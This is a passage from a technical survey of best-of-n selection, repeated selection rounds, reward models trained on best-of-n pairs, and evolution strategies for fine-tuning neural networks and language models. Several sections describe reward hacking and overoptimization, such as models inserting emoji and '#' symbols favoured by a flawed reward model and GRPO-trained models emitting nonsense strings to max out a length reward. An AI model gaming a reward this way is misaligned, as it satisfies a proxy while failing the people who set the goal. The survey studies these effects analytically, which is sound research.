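| 5 | best-of-32,768 | 9.40 | top 1 in 47,000 |

Five rounds require only 40 samples per prompt, instead of the 32,768 that a single equivalent round would need. Each round also looks mild, because it moves the model only 1.20 nats from where that round began. Adding up the rounds gives 6.0 nats, but the total divergence is 9.4 nats because every round favours the same answers that earlier rounds favoured.

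Sessa and colleagues observed this compounding on a summarisation task. The proxy reward levelled off when they trained models to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 once (sooner for smaller n), but kept rising when they trained models to imitate best-of-2 or best-of-4 repeatedly. As expected from the equivalence with a larger n, the repeated runs had essentially the same trade-off between score quantile and KL divergence as the single ones.

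Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that if the set of possible answers is finite, repeating the rounds endlessly leads the model to return only the highest-scoring answers, however small n is. To prevent this, a developer can mix the original model back in after each round by averaging log-probabilities. Yang and colleagues showed that, with suitable weights, the rounds then converge to a compromise between winning comparisons and staying close to the original model.

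The weights determine how much protection this gives. Suppose each round puts a weight w on the best-of-2 distribution and 1 − w on the original model. While the continuous formula applies, a model equivalent to best-of-m becomes equivalent to best-of-(1 − w + 2wm), where m need not be a whole number. With w = 0.4, m rises from 1 to 1.4, then to 1.72, and approaches 3. With w = 0.5, m grows by 0.5 every round until there are no better answers left to find.

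### Imperfect imitation

Actual training falls far short of best-of-nᵏ. In one of the RAFT experiments, best-of-8 sampling from the starting model had an average proxy reward of 2.48. A model that imitated those samples perfectly would have reached 2.48 after one round, but the fine-tuned model levelled off at 2.14 after 15 to 18 rounds. One likely reason is that each round trained on only 2,048 answers, to prompts drawn from a set of about 82,000. Amini and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on best-of-n answers gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

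Limited sampling also slows the spread of very rare errors. Suppose the base model produces a flawed answer once in a million times, and the reward model always ranks it first. Under perfect imitation with n = 8, that answer would make up 3% of answers after five rounds, 23% after six and 88% after seven. But a round with 2,048 prompts and eight answers to each has less than a 2% chance of producing the flaw even once, and the model can't learn from an answer it never sampled. A flaw that occurs once in a thousand answers would appear about 16 times in the first round, and could make up 40% of answers after three.

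Dong and colleagues encountered a common flaw of this kind when an early reward model favoured answers containing emoji and the # symbol. The language model quickly began putting these symbols in random places. The researchers noticed a sharp drop in the diversity of the selected answers, then cleaned or deleted the affected ones.

They also ran RAFT with two smaller reward models as proxies and used a larger model's scores as the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell for both RAFT and PPO, so imperfect imitation did not prevent overoptimization. With the weaker proxy, RAFT's true reward peaked much higher than PPO's but then dropped considerably.

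Fine-tuning on selected answers can also damage abilities that have little to do with the reward. Meta trained its third version only on answers sampled from the second, and the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data largely fixed such problems. Choosing between old and new answers by score would require rescoring them all with one reward model, because scores from different reward models have no common scale.

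### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The equivalence with best-of-nᵏ assumes that every round ranks answers in the same order. Meta instead collected new human comparisons of answers from its latest models every week, and retrained the reward model on them. *Llama 2* explains that a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the language model starts writing kinds of answers that the reward model was not trained on.

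Retraining the reward model can keep an error from compounding. If a flawed answer ranks first in one round, best-of-8 makes it eight times as common. If the retrained model then ranks it at the median, the next round makes it one-sixteenth as common. But this correction depends on annotators seeing the flaw, and they may miss it until earlier rounds have made it fairly common.

Meta also compared its reward models with a more general one trained on public preference data. It saw no sign that its own had diverged from human preferences, and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. This is weak evidence, because Meta reported no comparison run with a fixed reward model, and the general reward model might share some of the same errors. When Meta compared its chat models with ChatGPT, GPT-4 as judge gave Meta's models a smaller advantage than Meta's own reward model did, although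 the final version still won more than 60% of the time. The gap between the two judges' results could reflect some overoptimization, or the two judges favoring different qualities in a response.

### What a reward model learns from best-of-n pairs

The comparisons used to train a reward model often come from best-of-n selection too. An annotator or another model picks the best of n answers, and the developer pairs it with a rejected one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) worked out which reward a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs if the chosen answer is always the one with the highest hidden true reward.

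In the simplest case, the rejected answer is drawn independently from the base model. Let B(y) be the probability that best-of-n returns y. The pair "y chosen, y′ rejected" then has probability B(y)·π₀(y′), and the reverse has probability B(y′)·π₀(y). The odds of the first over the second are B(y)/π₀(y) divided by B(y′)/π₀(y′), which is the Bradley-Terry form. With unlimited data, the learned reward is therefore log(B(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that may differ for each prompt. For continuous scores, this equals (n − 1)·log u plus a constant, so it increases with the true reward.

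The sizes of the learned rewards depend on how the developer collected the data. For two answers at quantiles 0.9 and 0.5, the gap in learned reward is 0.59 when n = 2 and 4.11 when n = 8, so the reward model would predict a 64% preference for the better answer in the first case and 98% in the second. The annotator makes no errors in either case, and the true quality of the answers is the same. The gap also depends on the base model, and it widens when more of the base model's answers fall between the two.

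In practice, developers usually take the rejected answer from the same n candidates, either at random or by choosing the worst. The better answer in a given pair is then always the chosen one, so training can always reduce its loss by further widening the gap between the two. If the reward model's outputs are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the independent case as n grows.

With finite data, a large n can also make it harder to learn the order, because the chosen answers cluster at the top and few pairs compare middling ones. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, n = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than n = 8. But with few pairs, a larger n did better. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, 2,048 pairs with n = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with n = 2, but required generating twice as many answers.

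If a developer trains on the learned reward with a KL penalty, the reward's arbitrary scale affects the result. In the independent case, a penalty strength of 1 reproduces the best-of-n distribution that the data came from, and a strength of 0.5 gives best-of-(2n − 1). If the developer uses the reward only to choose the best of several answers, the n used to generate the training data affects the choice only through errors in the learned order.

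## Fitness shaping in natural evolution strategies and CMA-ES

An evolution strategy also selects in repeated rounds, but its candidates are usually lists of numbers, such as the settings of a robot controller. In each round, the algorithm draws a population of n candidates from a search distribution, gives each a score, called its fitness, and shifts the distribution towards those that scored well. The search distribution corresponds to the base model, except that it changes after every round. It is typically Gaussian, with its mean at the current best guess and a spread that determines how far from the mean the next candidates fall. The method needs no derivatives of the fitness function, so it works even when fitness comes from a simulation or a physical experiment.

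### Replacing fitness with ranks

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, start from the goal of raising the search distribution's average fitness. Let θ stand for the distribution's parameters, here its mean and spread, and π(z|θ) for the density at candidate z. They estimate the direction in which average fitness rises fastest as

(1/n) · Σ f(zₖ) · ∇ log π(zₖ|θ)

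and call it the search gradient. The term ∇ log π(zₖ|θ) is the direction in which the parameters must change to raise the density at zₖ fastest. Each candidate therefore pulls the distribution towards itself in proportion to its fitness.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-density at a sample z with respect to m is (z − m)/σ². This grows as σ shrinks, so the search becomes unstable as it nears an optimum. Wierstra and colleagues therefore use the natural gradient, which measures the size of a change by the KL divergence between the old and new distributions. For the mean, this multiplies the gradient by σ², leaving z − m.

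The natural gradient still depends on the units of fitness. Fitness shaping removes this dependence by sorting the candidates from best to worst and replacing f(zₖ)/n with a fixed weight for the candidate in place k:

wₖ = max(0, log(n/2 + 1) − log k) / Σⱼ max(0, log(n/2 + 1) − log j) − 1/n

With four candidates, the numerators are log 3 = 1.099 for the best, log 3 − log 2 = 0.405 for the next, and 0 for the other two. Dividing by their sum gives 0.730, 0.270, 0 and 0, and subtracting 1/4 gives weights of 0.480, 0.020, −0.25 and −0.25. The table compares these weights with raw fitnesses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then with the same fitnesses after the 4 is replaced by 1,000.

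| Candidate's position | Fitness | Share of total fitness | Share if the best scores 1,000 | Rank-based weight in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% | −0.25 |
| −0.3 | 2 | 20% | 0.2% | −0.25 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 30% | 0.3% | 0.020 |
| 1.5 | 4 or 1,000 | 40% | 99.4% | 0.480 |

Suppose the search distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learning rate is 1. The rank-based weights move the mean to 1.10 in both cases. Raw fitness moves it to 1.35 in the first case and to 375 in the second. Adding 100 to each of the original fitnesses would also change the raw step, to 11.35. The four positions happen to average 0.1 instead of 0, so the constant adds 100 × 0.1 = 10.

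Subtracting 1/n makes the weights sum to zero, which prevents a similar problem. Suppose the candidates are bit strings and all four start with a 1. The ranking then gives no reason to prefer a 1 in that position, but weights that sum to 1 would still make it more likely. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) points out this flaw in an older algorithm for bit strings. With weights that sum to zero, the four candidates' effects on that position cancel, so the probability of a 1 there doesn't change.

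In the experience of Wierstra and colleagues, the exact weights matter little if they depend only on rank and never increase from best to worst. Evenly spaced weights also work. They ask that the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, so that the choice of weights stays separate from the learning rate. With their formula, the sum is exactly 1 for n = 4 and 1.12 for n = 10, and it approaches 1.21 for large populations.

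With 100 candidates, 31 have positive weights, and the best has a weight of only 0.072. A single misjudged candidate therefore influences one step much less than it would in best-of-100, which selects only the highest-scoring candidate.

### From genetic algorithms to CMA-ES

Many early genetic algorithms gave each member of the population offspring in proportion to its fitness. With fitnesses of 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, the best member would produce nearly all the offspring, and the population would soon lose its diversity. With fitnesses of 1,001, 1,002, 1,003 and 1,004, the best would produce only 25.04% of them, and selection would almost stop. In 1989, Darrell Whitley used a genetic algorithm called GENITOR to argue for allocating offspring by rank instead. Ollivier and colleagues cite his work for the warning that extreme values can make a search based on average fitness unstable.

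Evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced in the 1960s and 1970s, kept the best candidates and discarded the rest, so they already used only the candidates' rank order. Their best-known descendant is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Hansen and Ostermeier described in 2001. It is widely used for difficult numerical problems. Toure, Auger and Hansen (2021), in *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions*, report that one of its Python packages had more than 300,000 weekly downloads in September 2022.

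CMA-ES draws candidates from a Gaussian and moves the mean to a weighted average of roughly the better half. The weights fall with rank and usually sum to 1. The formula of Wierstra and colleagues, which they based on the one in CMA-ES, has this form before the final subtraction, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 for the best two of four. CMA-ES also learns a covariance matrix C, which describes how widely the candidates spread in each direction. Its core updates are

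m ← m + η_m · Σ wₖ(xₖ − m)

C ← C + η_C · Σ wₖ((xₖ − m)(xₖ − m)ᵀ − C)

where xₖ is the candidate in place k, and η_m and η_C are learning rates. The update to C widens the distribution in directions where the best candidates lie far from the mean and narrows it in others. If the good solutions lie along a narrow ridge, the population gradually stretches out along it.

The full algorithm also adjusts an overall step size. In a simplified version that Toure and colleagues analyse, the step size grows when the weighted average of the selected moves is longer than it would be if the candidates were ranked at random. Fitness affects these updates only through the order of the candidates, so CMA-ES is invariant to every strictly increasing transformation of the fitness function.

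In 2010, two groups showed that the core updates follow the natural gradient of average fitness when η_m and η_C are equal. They introduced ranks afterwards as a practical improvement. Replacing fitness with ranks changes the objective that the gradient follows, and Ollivier and colleagues derived the new one.

### A target that moves with the population

Information-geometric optimization, the general framework of Ollivier and colleagues, replaces a candidate's fitness with w(u), where u is the candidate's score quantile, as in best-of-n but within the current search distribution, and w is a fixed function that never decreases. A typical choice is truncation, where w is 1 for, say, the best quarter of candidates and 0 for the rest.

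At each step, the algorithm holds the values w(u) fixed, moves the distribution in the direction that raises their average, and then recomputes the quantiles under the new distribution. Ollivier and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the rank-based updates of natural evolution strategies and CMA-ES approach this procedure rather than one that maximises average fitness.

The target therefore changes at every step. Suppose w is 1 for the best quarter of candidates and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.25. If a step raises the share of candidates above the old threshold from 25% to 30%, the average under the old quantiles rises to 0.30. But the new quantiles set a higher threshold, which only 25% of the new distribution exceeds, so the average returns to 0.25. Ties aside, the recomputed average is 0.25 for every fitness function and every search distribution, so it cannot measure progress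 over a whole run.

When each population is compared only with the one before it, a series of improvements can even lead back to the start. If w(u) = u, the average weight of a new population is its win rate against the current one. For example, population A could have fitnesses 2, 4 and 9, B could have 1, 6 and 8, and C could have 3, 5 and 7, with the three values in each population equally likely. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. A search that always moved to a population that beats the current one could therefore go from B to A to C and back to B.

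### When each step is an improvement

Truncation prevents such cycles. Akimoto and Ollivier (2013) proved in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* that if w selects the best fraction q, the fitness threshold for that fraction never falls from one step to the next. In the example above, the thresholds for the best third are 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, so moving from A to C would lower the threshold.

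Their proof treats each update as fitting a new distribution to a mixture of the current distribution, with weight 1 − δ, and its best quarter, with weight δ, where δ is the step size. The current distribution is already the best possible fit to itself, so any overall gain must come from a better fit to the best quarter. The logarithm of the ratio between the new and old densities therefore has a positive average over the best quarter. By Jensen's inequality, the ratio itself averages more than 1 there, so the new distribution puts more than 25% of its probability above the old threshold. The new distribution's threshold for its best quarter must then be higher, or at least as high if many candidates tie.

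The result holds for every fitness function and any step size up to 1, whereas in ordinary gradient ascent the largest safe step depends on the function. Akimoto and Ollivier also extended the proof to the core updates of CMA-ES, with different learning rates below 1 for the mean and the covariance matrix.

The proof requires truncation weights, whereas CMA-ES normally gives higher-ranked candidates more weight, and natural evolution strategies also use negative weights. The proof also assumes an infinite population. With a finite population, the probability that the threshold improves approaches 1 as the population grows, but the size needed to reach a given probability can depend on the fitness function. Akimoto and Ollivier note that practical populations can have ten members or fewer.

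Steady improvement does not guarantee that the search reaches an optimum either. The cross-entropy method, which their theorem covers, fits a new Gaussian to the best candidates in each round. If fitness rises linearly without limit and the method keeps the best quarter of candidates, each round moves the mean by 1.27 standard deviations but cuts the standard deviation to 49% of its previous value. The selection threshold improves every round, yet the search stalls 2.5 initial standard deviations from its starting point. The CMA-ES update measures the spread of the selected candidates around the old mean instead of the new one. With learning rates of 1, the standard deviation would grow by 36% per round, and the search would keep moving.

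Rank-based weights are not the only ones with such a guarantee. Akimoto and Ollivier proved that average fitness never falls if fitness is never negative and each weight is proportional to raw fitness divided by its current average. This proof also assumes an infinite population, so it does not cover the single score of 1,000 in a population of four. The advantage of ranks is that an improvement in the threshold is still an improvement after any strictly increasing transformation of fitness, while an increase in average fitness may not remain an increase.

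### Bounded steps and outliers

Knowing the possible weights in advance lets us bound the size of a step. For small steps and large populations, Ollivier and colleagues bound the KL divergence between successive distributions by ½δ² times the variance of w(u) for a uniform u. If w is 1 for the best quarter and 0 otherwise, this variance is 0.1875, so a step with δ = 0.1 moves the distribution by at most 0.001 nats, whatever the fitness function. The actual step can be much smaller than the bound, because good candidates on opposite sides of the mean pull it in opposite directions. In best-of-n with continuous scores, by contrast, n determines the KL divergence exactly.

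As with repeated rounds of best-of-n, many small steps in the same direction can cover a long distance. Ollivier and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 1 and a linear fitness function. If the algorithm selects the better half, a step with δ = 0.1 moves the mean by about 0.04, which is a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats. Over a hundred such steps, the divergences of the individual steps add up to 0.08 nats, but the final mean is 4 standard deviations from the initial one, and the divergence between the two distributions is 8 nats.

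Rank-based weights also limit the damage from an outlier. Auger and Hansen explain that an error in the fitness value matters only if it changes the result of a comparison (*Linear convergence of comparison-based step-size adaptive randomized search*, 2013). In the four-candidate example, the best candidate's score could be mistakenly recorded as 1,000 without affecting the step.

If the worst candidate, at −1.2, gets the mistaken 1,000 instead, it ranks first. Raw fitness would then move the mean to −298. The rank-based weights would move it to −0.57, instead of the 1.10 that the correct order would give, so the step has a reasonable size but goes in the wrong direction.

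Random errors of this kind affect different candidates in different rounds, so later steps can correct them. Ollivier and colleagues show that a noisy fitness function is equivalent to an exact function of the candidate and a hidden random number, so their results on large populations also apply to noisy functions. Noise still affects the search even with an infinite population, because a candidate whose score falls inside the best quarter only some of the time has an average weight between 0 and 1. The weights therefore distinguish less sharply between good and bad candidates. An error that recurs whenever the search visits the same region does not average out.

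### Convergence proofs that cover every rescaling

Invariance also makes theorems more general. To minimise x² from x = 3, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves to 2.4. The function exp(x²) ranks all points in the same order, but its slope at 3 is about 48,600, so the same method jumps to −4,859. An evolution strategy would make identical moves on both functions. Auger and Hansen prove that, for a broad class of comparison-based algorithms, the same starting state and random numbers produce the same sequence of means and step sizes on a function and on any strictly increasing transformation of it.

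A proof of convergence on one function therefore holds for every strictly increasing transformation of that function, including discontinuous ones. Test results, including failures, generalise in the same way.

Researchers usually aim to prove linear convergence, meaning that in the long run the distance to the optimum shrinks by a roughly constant factor per iteration. If the factor is 0.9, each additional decimal place of accuracy takes about 22 iterations. According to Toure and colleagues, no comparison-based algorithm can converge faster than linearly.

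Auger and Hansen developed a method for proving this on scaling-invariant functions. On such a function, if one point scores at least as well as another, it still does after both move towards or away from the optimum by the same factor. The squared distance to the optimum is a simple example, but the class also includes functions whose regions of good solutions have irregular, non-convex shapes. If the algorithm also works the same way regardless of position or scale, the next value of the distance to the optimum divided by the step size depends only on its current value and fresh random numbers. If this ratio settles into a stable pattern, the average progress per iteration approaches a constant.

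Auger and Hansen assumed this stability, and Toure and colleagues proved it for strategies that average several selected candidates and adapt one step size for all directions. Their proof covers strictly increasing transformations of smooth scaling-invariant functions with a single optimum, provided that the step size tends to grow when fitness is linear. They also proved that the rate of progress approaches a constant, but researchers have to run simulations to find out whether the distance to the optimum shrinks or grows.

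The proof for full CMA-ES took longer because the covariance matrix changes as well. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) established some of the required properties and showed that linear behaviour would follow from the rest. *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* (Gissler, 2026) reports that researchers have since completed the proof, and extends the theory to smooth functions with several optima. An evolution strategy with step-size adaptation converges linearly to a local minimum with high probability if the function curves upwards in every direction at that minimum and the strategy starts close enough to it with a small enough step size. It may then settle there even when a better minimum exists elsewhere.

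### Convergence to the wrong optimum

All these guarantees apply to the function the algorithm optimizes, even if that function is a flawed proxy for the true reward. Suppose the true reward is −(x − 2)², the proxy reward is −(x − 5)², and a search on the proxy starts near 0 with a small spread. If it converges as the theorems describe, its mean ends at 5. The proxy reward rises throughout, while the true reward rises from about −4 to 0 as the mean reaches 2, then falls to −9, which is lower than at the start.

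Below 2, the two rewards agree on the order of every pair, so the pairwise error is zero while the whole population lies there. Between 2 and 5 they disagree on every pair, so the error is 100% once the whole population has moved into that range. A single round of best-of-n limits how much more common an output can become, but a full run of an evolution strategy does not, because each step starts from the distribution the previous step produced. Checking the proxy on the initial population therefore reveals little about its accuracy where the search ends up.

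## Evolution strategies for neural networks, where rewards are noisy or tied

Most of the results in the previous section assume that each candidate has one fixed fitness and that candidates rarely tie. Both assumptions often fail for neural networks. A network can score 0 on one attempt at a game and 100 on the next, and two networks that answer the same 16 questions often get the same number right.

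### Ranking the returns of game-playing networks

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Each candidate was a full set of network weights, and its fitness was its return, the total reward it earned in one episode of the task. The method is a simplified natural evolution strategy, which updates the current weights θ by

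θ ← θ + (α/nσ) · Σ Fₖεₖ

where εₖ is a Gaussian noise vector, Fₖ is the return of the network with weights θ + σεₖ, α is the learning rate, and σ is the size of the noise, which stays fixed throughout training. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under 10 minutes. On Atari, an hour of training used about as much computation as a day of A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm of the time. It did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

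Salimans and colleagues replaced the returns with ranks before each update. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, give pseudocode for the method, which tests each noise vector in both directions, as θ + σε and θ − σε, and ranks the scores of all the networks together. These ranks do not sum to zero, but this does not affect the update, because a constant added to every weight cancels within each mirrored pair.

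Salimans and colleagues report that ranks remove the influence of outliers and make the search less likely to settle into a local optimum early in training. The first benefit follows directly from the fixed weights, and the second may have the same cause. Early in training, one network may find a mediocre strategy that earns something while the others earn almost nothing, and raw returns would then pull the whole search towards it.

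### When the better policy usually loses

Suppose policy A always earns 10, while policy B earns 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. B's average return is 40, four times A's, but if only these two are ranked, each on a single return, A ranks first 60% of the time. The ranking does not change under any rescaling of the observed returns, but it does not preserve the order of the expected returns.

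In a larger population with evenly spaced weights, a network's average weight depends on how often it beats a randomly chosen member. If most of the others always earn 50, B beats them 40% of the time and A never does, so B now gets the higher average weight. Whether A or B gets more weight therefore depends on the rest of the population.

Raw returns avoid this problem. The update sums them, so noise averages out over many candidates and the average step follows the gradient of the expected return. But a few lucky episodes can dominate any single step.

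Another option is to average several episodes for each policy before ranking. B then ranks higher 64% of the time with two episodes each, and 92% with five. But an average depends on the sizes of the returns, so averaging gives up some of the invariance.

Running more episodes per candidate also leaves less computation for testing more candidates. Lange, Tang and Tian (2023) studied this trade-off in *NeuroEvoBench* by adding Gaussian noise to the returns of a simulated walking robot. At every noise level, more candidates helped more than extra episodes per candidate. If the noise has the same distribution for every candidate, the worse of two candidates never wins more than half the time, so a larger population can average out the mistakes. This doesn't settle cases like B's, because extra candidates cannot correct a comparison that favours the worse policy on average.

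### From ranks to z-scores in language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. To keep the method simple, they left out mirrored pairs and standardised the rewards to z-scores instead of ranking them. Their population had only 30 models, whereas earlier studies used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. Each perturbed model chose its most likely next word, so the same weights always gave the same answers.

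The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies, 17.9 with PPO, and 21.4 with the better of two versions of GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

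Later comparisons did not confirm so large a lead. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same implementation of the evolution strategy and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight model-task combinations. The table shows Countdown accuracy for the two models that both groups tested. For Qiu and colleagues, it shows the better of their GRPO versions.

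| Model | Evolution strategy (Qiu) | GRPO (Qiu) | Evolution strategy (Abdi) | GRPO (Abdi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, the two groups got similar results from the evolution strategy, but GRPO did more than twice as well in the second study. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in GRPO implementations, settings or evaluation may explain the gap. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tested a newer 4-billion-parameter model. The evolution strategy scored higher than GRPO on all four tasks, including Countdown (78.6% against 74.5%). Evolution strategies therefore seem competitive with GRPO, but much of their original lead probably came from a weak GRPO baseline.

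### The claim about reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also say that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways its designers did not intend. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of that length received the maximum reward.

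With a weak KL penalty or none, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. Models trained with the evolution strategy, which had no KL penalty, never produced such strings while earning similar rewards, averaging 0.89 and 0.92 in its two settings. Their KL divergence from the original model averaged 0.27 and 0.81, compared with 0.86 to 1.59 for GRPO, excluding the GRPO models that hacked the reward.

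Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO explores by choosing each token at random, which gives it many chances to find one that exploits the reward. The second is that the evolution strategy raises the average reward of many models with similar weights, and a hack that works for one of them usually fails for the others. Neither explanation involves ranks, which the evolution strategy doesn't use. GRPO also standardises its rewards, within each group of answers, so the difference between the two methods isn't evidence that normalisation prevents hacking.

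The second explanation seems plausible for fragile hacks such as nonsense symbols. But averaging over nearby models offers no protection if they all share a bad behaviour that earns high reward, such as guessing a single word. The experiment also covered only one task, with four runs per setting. The comparisons by Abdi and by Hoy used tasks with checkable answers, so they don't test the claim about hacking directly.

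Findings from two groups cast doubt on the idea that evolution strategies generally stay closer to the original model. Hoy and colleagues found that training on Countdown shifted the model's Countdown answers by 0.21 nats with the evolution strategy and 0.38 with GRPO. But when they then trained on mathematics, the model's chemistry answers shifted by 0.62 nats with the evolution strategy and 0.01 with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues found that training on Countdown with an evolution strategy reduced accuracy on a test of common sense by about 10%, and that this accuracy kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off, whereas it stayed stable with GRPO.

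### Steps that are long even when rewards say little

Normalisation helps explain this drift. The squares of N z-scores always add up to N, so the rewards barely affect the length of a step. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that this length is close to α√(d/N), where d is the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and a population of 30, the part of the step in irrelevant directions is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part.

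Over T steps, these irrelevant movements add up like a random walk, to a distance of about α√(dT/N). With the settings Hoy and colleagues used (α = 0.00075, about 4 billion parameters, N = 30), this formula gives 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. The formula therefore predicts almost all of the distance the weights travelled without using the rewards.

Rank-based weights would cause the same drift, since the sum of their squares is also fixed when no scores tie. Both methods stop a huge reward from causing a huge step, but they also stop the step from shrinking when the rewards contain little information.

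Dailey and colleagues found that rewards behave as if they were noisy even when the model always chooses the most likely word, which removes the randomness from its answers. Tiny changes to the weights flip individual answers, so accuracy fluctuates even across weight changes much smaller than the perturbation scale σ. In their simplest model of this effect, noise as large as the real differences between candidates reduces the useful part of the step to 71% of its noise-free length, and noise three times as large reduces it to 32%, while the step's total length stays the same. Increasing σ makes the real differences stand out more from the noise, but perturbations that are too large no longer show which directions improve the reward near the current weights.

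At the values of σ that worked well, Dailey and colleagues found that nearly all the perturbed models scored worse than the current model partway through training, yet the current model continued to improve. In a space with billions of dimensions, all the perturbations have almost the same length and do similar damage, so the remaining differences in score still depend on which directions are better. Ranks and z-scores use only those differences, so neither method needs a perturbed model that beats the current one.

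Following only the best of the 30 perturbations, scaled down to the length of a normal step, also worked, but clearly less well than the weighted sum. Each perturbation contains a little information about the useful direction, and averaging them reduces the noise in the other directions.

### A population of two

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found a case where z-scores can ruin training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on school mathematics and question classification, and rewarded each perturbed model for the share of 16 questions it answered correctly. They used mirrored pairs, each contributing only the difference between its two scores.

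With two pairs per step, standardising these differences made accuracy collapse towards zero in all six combinations of model and task. Using the raw differences prevented the collapse in all six and raised accuracy in five, while the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics held steady.

Standardising two unequal numbers always gives +1 and −1. If a is greater than b, their mean is (a + b)/2, so a lies (a − b)/2 above it and b the same distance below. The standard deviation, by which these distances are divided, is also (a − b)/2. A gap of one question in 16 therefore counts as much as a gap of eight. For two unequal numbers, the z-score is thus a rank-based weight and is invariant to every strictly increasing transformation.

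With more numbers, z-scores preserve the ratios between gaps but still discard their overall size. Raw differences make the step smaller when the candidates barely differ, and Cho and Han attribute the collapse to losing this effect.

The experiment also changed two other things, including the step length. Both versions used the same learning rate, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's measured accuracies on mathematics imply a typical raw difference of about 0.13, so standardising made the steps roughly seven times as long. A lower learning rate might also have prevented the collapse.

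Standardising the differences between paired scores also subtracts their mean, which can reverse a direction. Suppose the two models in the first pair score 0.75 and 0.5, and those in the second score 0.625 and 0.5. The positive direction did better in both pairs, by 0.25 and 0.125. The z-scores of these differences are +1 and −1, so the update moves the weights against the second noise vector. The method of Salimans and colleagues would rank all four models together, which would keep the right sign for both vectors.

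Cho and Han don't claim that two pairs are always enough, or that normalisation explains why Qiu and colleagues used 30 models. They suggest setting a minimum for the standard deviation, so that tiny gaps lead to small steps, but they haven't tested this.

### Ties under binary rewards

When each answer is simply right or wrong, the two models in a pair often tie. Cho and Han estimate how often from the accuracy p, the number of questions B, and the correlation ρ between the two models' correctness on each question. The difference in correctness on one question is −1, 0 or 1, with mean 0 and variance 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). If the total over B questions is roughly normal, the probability of a tie is about

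1/√(4πB · p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 mathematics questions, the formula gives a tie rate of 18.6%, and the measured rate was 19.0%. Both pairs would then tie in about 3.6% of steps, which is too rare to explain the collapse. With four questions, 40% of pairs tied, so both would tie in 16% of steps.

A rank-based method needs a rule for ties. An ordinary sorting routine gives tied candidates different ranks, perhaps according to their position in a list. If all 30 models had the same score, they would still receive the full range of weights, and the search would take a full-length step in a random direction. Giving tied candidates the average of the ranks they occupy avoids this, because all 30 models would then have the same weight, which is zero after centring.

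When scores take only two values, centred average ranks and z-scores are proportional. Suppose one of 30 candidates passes a test and the others fail. Dividing the centred ranks by 30 gives a weight of 0.483 for the pass and −0.017 for each failure, while the z-scores are 5.39 and −0.19. The rank-based step is only about 31% as long as it would be with 30 distinct scores, but the z-scored step stays the same length. Average ranks therefore shrink the step when most candidates tie, but without ties they still give a tiny lead the same weight as a large one.

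### Direct comparisons of ranks and z-scores

Lange and colleagues compared raw returns, z-scores, centred ranks and returns rescaled to between −1 and 1, using the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues. Centred ranks were a good default, but raw returns did better on Fetch, a simulated robot-control task. The comparison used small networks and three runs per setting, so it provides little evidence about language models. Ackermann and Peluchetti treated the choice between raw scores and ranks as a setting to tune on their standard test functions.

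For language models, *EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers both z-scores and ranks, but its standard experiments don't use ranks, and it reports no comparison of the two.

The choice between ranks and z-scores should matter most when rewards have extreme values. No z-score in a population of 30 can exceed 5.39, which limits the influence of an outlier. But if 29 scores lie between 0 and 1 and the last is 1,000, the 29 all get z-scores of about −0.19, and the differences between them almost disappear, whereas ranks would still distinguish them by their order. Accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, so Qiu and colleagues probably lost little by not using ranks. A learned reward model's scores often have no such limits, so ranks could make a larger difference there.

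## The 2022 experiment that measured best-of-n against a known true reward

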